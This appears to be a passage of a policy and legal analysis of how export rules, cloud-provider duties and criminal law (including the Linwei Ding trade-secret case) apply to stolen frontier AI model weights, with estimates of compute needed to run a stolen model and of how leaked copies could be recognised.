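The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A chip's total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned, so at most 757 H100s fit under the limit.

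It takes fewer chips to reach the limit if they are newer. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them, would exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. However, that allowance applied to shipments, while the new limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use.

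An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together if their networks let them share work as a single system. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear whether an operator must add up what it provides to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they would have about 12.7 million. Whether the operator needed a licence would depend on how BIS interprets the rule.

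### What a seller has to know

The licence requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", which under export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day explains, so asking no questions does not necessarily avoid it. Under the new rule, the seller should also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

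These checks extend beyond the data centre's own customers. According to Holland & Knight, they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies a Chinese company with models. A Singaporean start-up that rents a large group of chips and sells access to a chatbot in Shanghai could be such a customer. The data centre may never have dealt with the start-up's customers, so it would have to write questions about them into its contracts.

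Sellers must also keep records of what they learn, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Even when no licence is needed, they must tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one. The rule therefore makes chip sellers responsible for some of the record keeping and verification that *Governing Through the Cloud* assigned to cloud companies. It also gives foreign data centres a strong reason to check their customers, since they may otherwise be unable to buy more chips.

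None of these questions is about the weights, so a data centre could identify the owner of every customer and comply fully with the rule without learning that one customer was running a stolen model.

### Whether BIS had the authority

It is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS the power to impose all of this. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. BIS then claimed a similar power without one, even though it had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

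BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. That is reasonable for the part about selling chips to a data centre, because the chips cross a border and BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods. The argument is weaker when the chips are already in place and the operator signs a new customer. BIS can reply that its regulations define "transfer" to include a change of use, but a court might still conclude that Congress did not intend "transfer" to cover the sale of computing time.

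BIS also said that a control dating from 2023 already required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It said companies that had violated this control should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the older advice have a fair complaint, and any that BIS penalises would have good reason to challenge its interpretation in court.

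### How a stolen model fits under the threshold

The threshold seems well chosen for large-scale training. Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s, just under the threshold, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would need about ten and a half years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the old control on weights began. To train such a model in a reasonable time, a company would have to far exceed the threshold.

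Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Nvidia's H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory, 141 gigabytes. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model but with little room left for each conversation's temporary data. Sixteen hold 2,256 gigabytes and should run it comfortably. If the thief stored each weight in four bits instead of the developer's eight, the file would shrink by half and fit on four chips, probably with some loss of quality.

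| Use | Chips | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the one-terabyte model, compressed to half its size | 4 H200s | 63,328 | 0.5% |
| Running the same model uncompressed | 16 H200s | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| Smallest group of these chips over the limit | 758 H100s or H200s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months | 30,000 H100s | 474,960,000 | About 4,000% |

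These estimates are based on memory size, and a real deployment might need more or fewer chips depending on the model's design. But 47 groups of 16 chips would fit under the limit, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, one group would cost about $1,150 a day. If it produced 1,000 tokens a second, it could write around 65 million words a day, far more than a small criminal or terrorist group could use.

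Lowering the threshold to 250,000 TPP would cover the 16 chips but would also affect many small companies that have not stolen a model. The rule would still apply only to companies linked to the listed countries, so a criminal gang in Romania or a disgruntled employee in California could rent as many chips as they could afford. It would also still depend on the number of chips, regardless of what was running on them. It could therefore hinder a large Chinese company that wanted to offer a model to millions of people through overseas data centres, whether or not the model was stolen.

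### What a duty aimed at leaks would require

No existing law or published proposal appears to set out a complete duty for cloud companies to deal with stolen weights. Such a duty could require them to provide secure hosting, recognise known stolen files, act on notices, preserve evidence and report incidents. Laws written for other purposes already contain several of these requirements.

To protect the developer's original copy, a law could require providers that host frontier weights to let the developer hold the encryption keys, log all access to the machines by their own staff, and tell the developer quickly about a break-in. The European Union's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires many cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It does not set special standards for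 model weights. A warning to the authorities may also not reach the developer in time to limit the damage, but requiring providers to warn the developer directly would be a small addition.

To recognise stolen files, providers would need a list of identifying codes from developers. Developers might hesitate to supply codes for unreleased models, since providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models. An independent body could keep the list and add a model only after a confirmed leak. Developers would then reveal less, and providers would search only for files from models known to have leaked.

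Action on notice means the provider must respond when a developer or an official tells it where a stolen copy is. A useful notice would include the account or machine involved, the sender's evidence that the model is stolen, and a contact who can answer questions at any hour. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to accept notices of illegal content and deal with them promptly. The provider should normally suspend access before it deletes anything, in case the notice is wrong. Whether a host that ignores a valid notice should face prosecution is a separate question for criminal law.

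The definition of a stolen model would need to be narrow. If a notice could cover suspected distillation, a developer might use it to shut down cloud customers who run a competitor's open-weight model. Limiting notices to copies of the weights and versions derived directly from them would prevent most of this misuse, because copying is easier to prove than distillation.

To preserve evidence, a provider should make a protected copy of a machine's memory before switching the machine off, provided that this does not leave a dangerous service running for long. Shutting down erases the memory, which may contain the unencrypted weights or the keys to other copies. The provider's records of payments, logins and outgoing data could also show who controlled the account and whether the customer had sent the weights elsewhere. American law already lets investigators order a provider to preserve existing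 records for 90 days while they seek permission to read them.

Cloud providers that learn they are hosting leaked weights would have to report them to the developer and to a designated authority, which could warn other providers. There is a precedent in American law, which requires providers to report child abuse images when they learn of them but not to search for them. This duty would catch fewer copies of the weights than compulsory searching but would intrude much less on customers who have done nothing wrong.

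### Whether providers could recognise an altered copy

A provider can easily recognise an exact copy of leaked weights if it can read the file. A program computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that is the same for identical files and changes completely if even one bit differs. The developer can share the hash of its weights without revealing them, and the provider can compare it with the hashes of stored files. Accidental matches are unlikely enough to ignore.

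Even small changes to the file defeat the comparison. Splitting it, converting it to another format or storing the weights with less precision produces different hashes. People routinely do these things to make a model run on their own equipment, so even a user who was not trying to hide anything might escape detection.

Comparing the weights themselves is more robust. The weights in one layer of a model can be treated as a vector, a long list of numbers that has a direction and a length. Cosine similarity measures how closely this vector points in the same direction as the corresponding vector from another model. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two random vectors of a million numbers each, it is usually within about 0.002 of zero. If a thief retrained a stolen model and changed the vector by a tenth of its length in an unrelated direction, the similarity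 would be 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, which is too high to plausibly be a coincidence.

A more careful thief could disguise the model by rearranging it. Many of its internal units can change places without affecting its answers, as long as their connections move with them, but a simple comparison would then match the wrong numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, including models that had been trained further. Deliberate rearrangement could defeat these tests, so they developed another that first matches the units by their behaviour, and it worked against the disguises they tried.

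This is good evidence that an expert with both sets of weights can often recognise an altered copy, but weaker evidence that a cloud company could do so automatically across millions of files. The watermark that Brown and colleagues proposed might simplify the search, if it can withstand deliberate removal. Enough retraining would presumably destroy any resemblance eventually, though the thief would have to pay for it and might lose some of the abilities that made the model worth stealing.

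### False matches

Some matches would flag models that resemble a stolen model but were not stolen themselves. Suppose two companies each further train the same open-weight model, so that their models resemble each other. If somebody steals one and its developer adds it to the list, the other company's model could trigger an alarm. The search would have to exclude any resemblance that the shared original model explains, and a human expert should examine a match before the provider suspends the customer.

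Even a very accurate method can produce mostly false alarms if stolen models are rare. A provider that checked a million files a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would accuse ten innocent customers a day, or about 300 a month. If a real stolen copy appeared once a month, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Searching only the accounts named in a notice would largely avoid the problem, because somebody would already have a reason to suspect those accounts.

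### Encryption and privacy

All these comparisons require the provider to read the weights, and customers can prevent that. A thief can encrypt the file before uploading it, so the storage service holds only data it can't read. Confidential computing, where it works as intended, would hide a thief's running model from the provider just as it hides a developer's. A law that weakened confidential computing to help find stolen copies could make the original weights easier to steal.

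Confidential computing may eventually offer a way around the conflict. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, customers could use it to prove detailed facts about a job without revealing the underlying data. In principle, a small program could run inside the protected area, compare the weights with the list of stolen models and report only whether they matched. Customers would have to trust the program, and someone would need to ensure that customers could not show it one model and run another. For now, evidence that a provider can see from outside, such as the customer's identity, payments and network traffic, is more reliable.

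General scanning would also face legal obstacles. The Digital Services Act forbids EU governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store. In the United States, a provider that the government compels to search files may count as a government agent, in which case constitutional limits on searches would apply. These rules protect hospitals, law firms and journalists, who keep confidential files on the same services as everyone else. Both the legal limits and the need for confidentiality are good reasons to prefer narrow searches based on a notice.

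Keeping more records also puts customers' privacy at risk. A database of who rents AI chips would interest thieves, commercial rivals and governments that monitor dissidents. Heim and colleagues favour collecting only high-level information, such as the amount of computing a customer used. They also warn that new duties could make American providers less attractive to foreign customers, particularly public bodies. A Dutch ministry, for example, might reasonably hesitate to rent from a company that had to report on its customers to the US government.

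The cost would depend heavily on which duties applied and to which providers. To answer notices and preserve records, a provider would need a few staff, with somebody on call at night. Amazon already has such staff, but a company with one small data centre might have to hire them. Identifying every customer who rents 16 chips would cost much more in total and would delay many honest users to catch very few thieves. A duty that began with the largest providers would cover much of the market at lower cost, but would give thieves good reason to use a small provider.

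### Foreign providers and private hardware

A thief can also rent computing power in another country. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of cloud companies will work only if several countries adopt it, because AI work may otherwise move to places with weaker rules. This concern is stronger for stolen weights, since a copy can reach another country in a few hours and needs only a few chips to run.

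The November rule shows how the United States can influence data centres it does not control. Many of them want American chips, and BIS can attach conditions to access, which could include answering notices about stolen weights and preserving the evidence. These conditions would modestly extend the customer checks that BIS already expects, but the same doubts about its authority would apply. They would also have little effect on data centres that use Chinese chips or already have all the American chips they need.

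A thief with enough money could buy the machines instead of renting them. Sixteen H200s come in two servers that fit in one rack and draw roughly 20 kilowatts at full load. In May 2025, according to the National Law Review, BIS guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, about 500 times that load. No cloud company would see the weights on the two servers, know the owner's name or be able to answer a notice. Duties on providers are therefore likely to work best against people who lack the money, time or skill to set up their own equipment, and much less well against an intelligence service.

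## Existing criminal law and the Linwei Ding case

Duties on cloud companies do not affect a thief who runs stolen weights on private hardware, but the thief has probably still committed a crime. American law has no specific offence of leaking model weights, so prosecutors would have to use laws on trade secrets, espionage, computer fraud and exports. Nobody appears to have faced charges over frontier weights yet. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied documents about the company's AI data centres.

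### Four American offences

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model easily fit this definition. Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage cover the same acts but differ in what the accused must have intended. The table gives the maximum penalties for one count against an individual. The figures for the two trade-secret offences come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

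| Offence | Act | Mental element | Maximum penalty | A leak it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Taking, copying, passing on or knowingly receiving a trade secret without authorisation | Intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intent or knowledge that this will injure the owner | 10 years and $250,000 | An activist posts weights for free and wants nobody to profit |
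| Economic espionage | The same acts | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent it controls | 15 years and $5 million | An employee sells weights to a criminal gang |
| Computer fraud | Obtaining information by entering a computer, or part of one, without permission | Intentional access | Usually 5 years and $250,000 for a first offence involving information worth over $5,000 | An engineer copies files that the job allows them to open |
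| Export violation | Sending an item abroad, or releasing technology to a foreigner, without a required licence | Wilfulness, which generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful | 20 years and $1 million | An employee gives weights to another American |

All four require knowledge or intent, so an administrator who carelessly leaves a storage folder open commits none of them.

The theft offence is weakest against someone who leaks on principle. A prosecutor could argue that an activist who posted the weights meant companies to profit from them, but the defence would answer that the activist wanted to free the model, not enrich anybody. Economic espionage is broader in this respect because the benefit to the foreign government need not be economic, so an engineer who gave weights to a foreign ministry out of conviction could be guilty of it. An engineer who posted them publicly might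 escape both charges, unless a jury accepted that the engineer knew foreign governments would download them too. People who share a public torrent weeks later have a further defence, since the information may no longer be secret.

Computer-fraud law works well against outsiders who break in, but much less well against employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a law about which parts of a system a person may enter. As Sokhansanj explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), people do not violate the Act by looking at information they are allowed to see, even for a bad purpose. A researcher with ordinary access to the weights could therefore copy them without breaking this law.

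Export violations carry the longest sentence, but few leaks would now count as export violations, because most transfers of weights do not need a licence. Material that has been "published" is normally outside export law, and it is unclear whether this would include weights that somebody posts illegally.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its AI chips work efficiently. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about its data centres, which may be why prosecutors did not charge him with computer fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied files for almost a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored certain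 transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Prosecutors originally accused Ding of taking 500 files. By a hearing in May 2026, the total had grown to 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The government said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

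The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, similar machines built around another company's chips, a networking component, and the software that runs all of this. None covered model weights. The documents would have helped somebody who wanted to build an AI supercomputer, but not somebody who wanted a finished model. Ding copied the material by pasting it into a notes application, which would not have worked for a terabyte of weights.

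Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. One of its documents referred to experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

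In early December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. Security footage later showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad. Later in December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing, so it searched its records of his network activity and found the first uploads, about 19 months after they had begun. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

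The records helped prosecutors far more than they helped Google, which had them all along but did not look at them closely until long after Ding had taken the documents. If he had taken model weights and published them, Google would have been left with little more than strong evidence for a prosecution.

### The argument that too many people had access

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, after deliberating for three hours. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

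Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, however, Google used guards, badges, two-factor logins, confidentiality agreements and activity logs, and only employees whose duties related to the subject could see the trade secrets. Both accounts could be partly true, since the defence was referring to "many" of the documents and the charges concerned only 105 of them.

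The jury evidently thought Google had done enough to protect its secrets, and Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. The verdict does not establish how widely a company can share a secret before it loses protection. A developer that let every researcher download its weights would give a future defendant the same argument, and probably a stronger one, because employees can have ordinary reasons to share a design document but not the full file of weights. Restricting and logging access therefore makes theft harder and a thief easier to convict.

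The defence also stressed that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. This did not defeat the theft counts, because copying a secret with the necessary intent completes the offence. In his June order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

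### Why the espionage convictions failed

Economic espionage does not require the accused to work for a foreign state. In 2025 Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Chhabria refused, writing that the law contained no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Even then the judge thought this claim "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

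The prosecution had evidence of a connection to the Chinese state. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. He cited Chinese AI policy in presentations to investors. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom chips.

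The uploads ended in spring 2023, but the evidence about the state dated mostly from September to December. A person must have the criminal intent when committing the act, and Chhabria doubted that the later plans could show what Ding had wanted months earlier. At the second hearing on the question, prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably find Ding had planned to work with the state from the beginning, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

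They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he was contemplating dealings with the state. But the judge could not see how moving stolen documents to another device was a new theft, and said the government had not presented it to the jury as one.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence showed only that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Nothing indicated that his colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to an official. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* said that prosecutors had failed to prove he was working for China,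 which overstates what they had to prove.

Ding's incompetence also helped him. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observed that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Someone who copies everything within reach and thinks about buyers afterwards leaves much less evidence of purpose than someone who plans carefully.

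Chhabria's reasoning is persuasive about the uploads, since a job offer and a start-up explain them well enough. It would matter less if the thief had delivered something. The espionage offence covers sending and conveying secrets as well as taking them, so an engineer who stole weights for money in March and handed them to a foreign intelligence service in October would commit a new act in October, with its own intent. The difficult case is a thief whom the police catch after the theft but before the delivery, which is also the best time to catch one because nobody can recall the file once it has been handed over.

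### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Reports differ on the fine. Miller and the Vietnamese outlet Soha, in *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, give $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. The lower figure is better supported, but only the written judgment would settle the amount.

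Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, while the defence had sought three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". That is hard to reconcile with "feeble", unless the earlier remark was about Ding's dealings with the state. The judge's sentence exceeded the zero to six months recommended by the federal sentencing guidelines, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

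Other trade-secret sentences have been longer. Chenguang Gong, who took technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months for a single count, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber, received 18 months. According to the department, his judge called his offense the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of the sentence.

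A thief of frontier weights might face a much longer sentence than Ding. The sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, and courts may use the cost of developing a secret as one measure of that loss. For a leading model, that cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars. But a judge could find a small loss if the police recovered the only stolen copy before anyone used it.

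The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If it wins, the appeal court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. Ding is also appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

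On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. It acted under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft that does not require the government to prove its case to a jury. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied having invested and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. Sanctions let the US government punish companies it could not easily bring to court, but they do not test the disputed claim about MiraclePlus's investment at trial.

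### The British comparison

The UK's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The offence is in some ways broader than economic espionage under American law. It covers people who did not know their conduct was unauthorised but reasonably ought to have known. It also covers secrets that their owner did not protect, as long as the owner could reasonably be expected to protect them, so the argument about 160,000 readers would have carried less weight under the UK law.

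But British prosecutors must also prove a link to a foreign power. They can show either that the accused acted for or on behalf of one and knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so, or that the accused intended to benefit one. A foreign power can be a government, one of its agencies or its governing party, but not an ordinary private company. Ding would probably have escaped this offence as well. The "ought to have known" standard helps prosecutors only if the accused was in fact acting for a state, and Chhabria saw no indication of that. Otherwise they would have to prove intent, as prosecutors had to in San Francisco.

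The Act has a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, for information to which access is restricted to protect the safety or interests of the UK. It requires both the foreign link and a purpose that the accused knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to those interests. The offence might cover the weights of a model that the government treated as a security matter.

When no foreign power is involved, British law has more gaps than American law. It has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, and in *Oxford v Moss*, a 1970s case about a student who obtained an examination paper in advance, a court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. An employee who leaked weights might instead commit fraud by abusing a position of trust, which carries up to ten years in prison. That offence requires dishonesty and an intention either to make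 a gain, which may be for the employee, or to cause a loss or the risk of one. It might therefore apply to a principled leaker more easily than the American theft law does.

### Distillation

Distillation fits poorly into trade-secret law. The distiller collects only the kind of answers that any customer with an account can get. Sokhansanj argues that this makes the answers hard to treat as secret, even when a distiller collects millions. Copyright also fits poorly, because American law does not protect text without sufficient human authorship.

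A developer could reply that someone running thousands of coordinated accounts learns more about a model than any ordinary customer could. *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. Someone who looked up a single quote took nothing secret, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough quotes to compete with the database's owner. Sokhansanj thinks the precedent would not apply to distillation, because Compulife had a proprietary database and also alleged copying of its software code. A chatbot computes each answer on request and has no comparable store of finished answers. He considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed against the campaigns that developers have described.

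He makes an exception for distillers who obtain something the developer actually hides, such as a model's full reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. He knows of no evidence that this is happening, but the campaign against Gemini was apparently an attempt to get the model's hidden reasoning, which Google says it protected. If a similar attempt succeeded, the developer would have a much better claim.

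Computer-fraud law offers a more promising route to prosecution when customers use false identities. Breaking a website's terms of service is not generally a crime after *Van Buren*, so a customer who quietly trains a model on Claude's answers has probably not committed one. That may change if the developer closes the account and the customer returns under another name. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. An earlier civil decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, held that a company had broken the same law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

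Neither case quite matches the alleged campaigns. A distiller who invents a name and pays for a subscription is using a service that the developer sells to the public, which is different from logging in with somebody else's password. Prosecutors would have the strongest case against a company that received a written ban and then opened new accounts to get round it. Even that case would be harder to make if the company used a proxy service, because the service opens the fraudulent accounts and the company only buys access. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the company knew how the service operated.

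Prosecutors would also have to take the defendants into custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so charges would mainly threaten proxy operators in other countries and laboratory staff who travel abroad.

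## A crime of knowingly leaking model weights: elements and objections

American prosecutors have strong charges against someone who sells a developer's weights to a competitor or hands them to a foreign government. Their charges are weaker against an engineer who posts a dangerous model online believing that everyone should have it. A specific offence of knowingly leaking weights would cover that engineer, because the leak itself would be the crime, whoever gained from it. Neither the United States nor Britain has such an offence.

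### Why trade-secret law may not be enough

Trade-secret law treats a leak as an injury to the owner, but the owner's loss may not reflect the danger to the public. Suppose a company has spent $500 million on each of two models, one that writes advertising and one that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company might lose about the same amount if either leaked, but only the pathogen model's leak could lead to deaths among the public.

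The leaker's motive is also a poor guide to the danger of a leak. The theft and espionage offences depend on the benefit the accused intended or expected, but that motive does not change what a stranger can do with a copy downloaded from a public torrent.

Laws on other dangerous materials often apply whether or not anyone profits. In the United States, a person faces up to five years in prison for transferring certain listed pathogens or toxins to someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. The prosecutor does not have to show that anybody paid for the sample or that a foreign government wanted it. A law on leaking weights could also omit these requirements.

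Such an offence would also be easier to prove. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed because the evidence did not show that he meant to benefit the Chinese state when he copied Google's files. If the offence required only knowledge, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew what the files were and that taking them was unauthorised.

The gap in the law is narrow, however. An employee who sells weights already risks ten years in prison for theft, and a protester who leaks them might be convicted of the same crime if a jury decides that the protester meant other companies to profit. The new crime would matter mainly for people who leak on principle, out of spite or for attention, and no one is publicly known to have leaked a dangerous frontier model for any of these reasons.

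### What the published proposals would punish

The best-known early proposal for criminal penalties came from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that wrote an action plan under a $250,000 federal contract, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*. The State Department received the plan in February 2024 but did not endorse it. The summary of the plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), recommends that Congress create a criminal and civil liability regime that could settle blame for AI accidents and weaponisation. It does not mention people who leak weights.

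The full plan went further, proposing a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models, possibly with jail for offenders, according to The Decoder. *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the plan's other criminal provisions, including felonies for defying an order to stop and for breaching "the conditions", presumably of a licence. He thought that phrase might be too vague. These provisions mainly cover developers that defy a regulator rather than employees who betray their employer.

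The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill by an advocacy group in Washington, put the same part of Gladstone's plan into legal language. A company would have needed a separate permit to hold the weights of each "high-concern" model. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), knowingly violating the conditions of an approval would have been a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. An executive who gave weights to a forbidden recipient might well have committed this felony. Whether an ordinary employee would have is less clear, because the company would have held the permit. Someone who ran a leaked copy could have faced six months to a year in prison for the lesser crime of using a frontier model without a permit. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept the permits but based them on independent private audits.

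In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would ban exports to China of any technology or intellectual property that could contribute to AI capabilities. That would easily include weights, although the bill does not name them. The maximum of 20 years in prison reported by TechInformed (2025) would apply to wilful violations of the bill's import and export bans. A separate offence of intentionally transferring AI research to China or Chinese organisations would carry fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies, but no prison term.

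Hawley's bill is too broad and too narrow to serve as a law on leaks. It could punish a company for sending a harmless model to a Chinese university with the owner's consent, but it would not cover an employee who sold dangerous weights to a gang in Romania. The offence of transferring research also applies only to a "United States person", which would apparently exclude a foreign engineer in California on a temporary visa. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), Gupta and Reddie warned that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it.

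The 2026 bills on model theft are about distillation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Its opening section mentions weights, but it defines a "model extraction attack" in terms of querying a model, which an employee who copies a file does not do. It also targets only foreign people and companies. PolicyRisk notes that criminal penalties would apply to anyone who violated the resulting orders to freeze assets. A Senate counterpart, the BLADE Act of August 2026, also aims to deter "malign foreign actors", according to an announcement from the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026).

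None of these proposals creates a specific offence of knowingly leaking model weights. Gladstone's publication ban and the Center for AI Policy's permits come closest, but both depend on a much larger system of regulation. A legislature that wanted only the offence would have to draft it by combining parts of other laws.

### Which weights the law would protect

The law would need a threshold, because if it covered all private weights, leaking a small company's spam filter would be a serious crime. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Gladstone's plan described a leak from its tier starting at 10²⁴ operations as irreversible and a possible threat to national security. Mowshowitz objected that this tier included GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose leak he thought would not matter much. Gladstone replied that its figures were only examples.

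It would be better for a public body to decide before any leak whether the law covers a model, based on tests of what the model can do. The developer would then tell everyone with access that the law protects the weights. Private notice would be enough, since a published list might reveal an unreleased model. The notice would also help a prosecutor prove that the accused knew the weights were protected.

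The protection should also expire, because equally capable weights may be legal to download after a few years, and prison would then be hard to justify for leaking the older model. Each designation could lapse after two years unless the public body renewed it, and a court should be able to review it. Without these limits, officials might designate every large model as a precaution, and companies might welcome the free protection for their business.

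The definition would have to include altered copies and substantial parts of a model. Otherwise, a leaker could escape liability by compressing the file first, or two employees could do so by each posting half. The definition should exclude training methods and other know-how, because people cannot change jobs without taking some of it with them.

### Taking, sharing and harm

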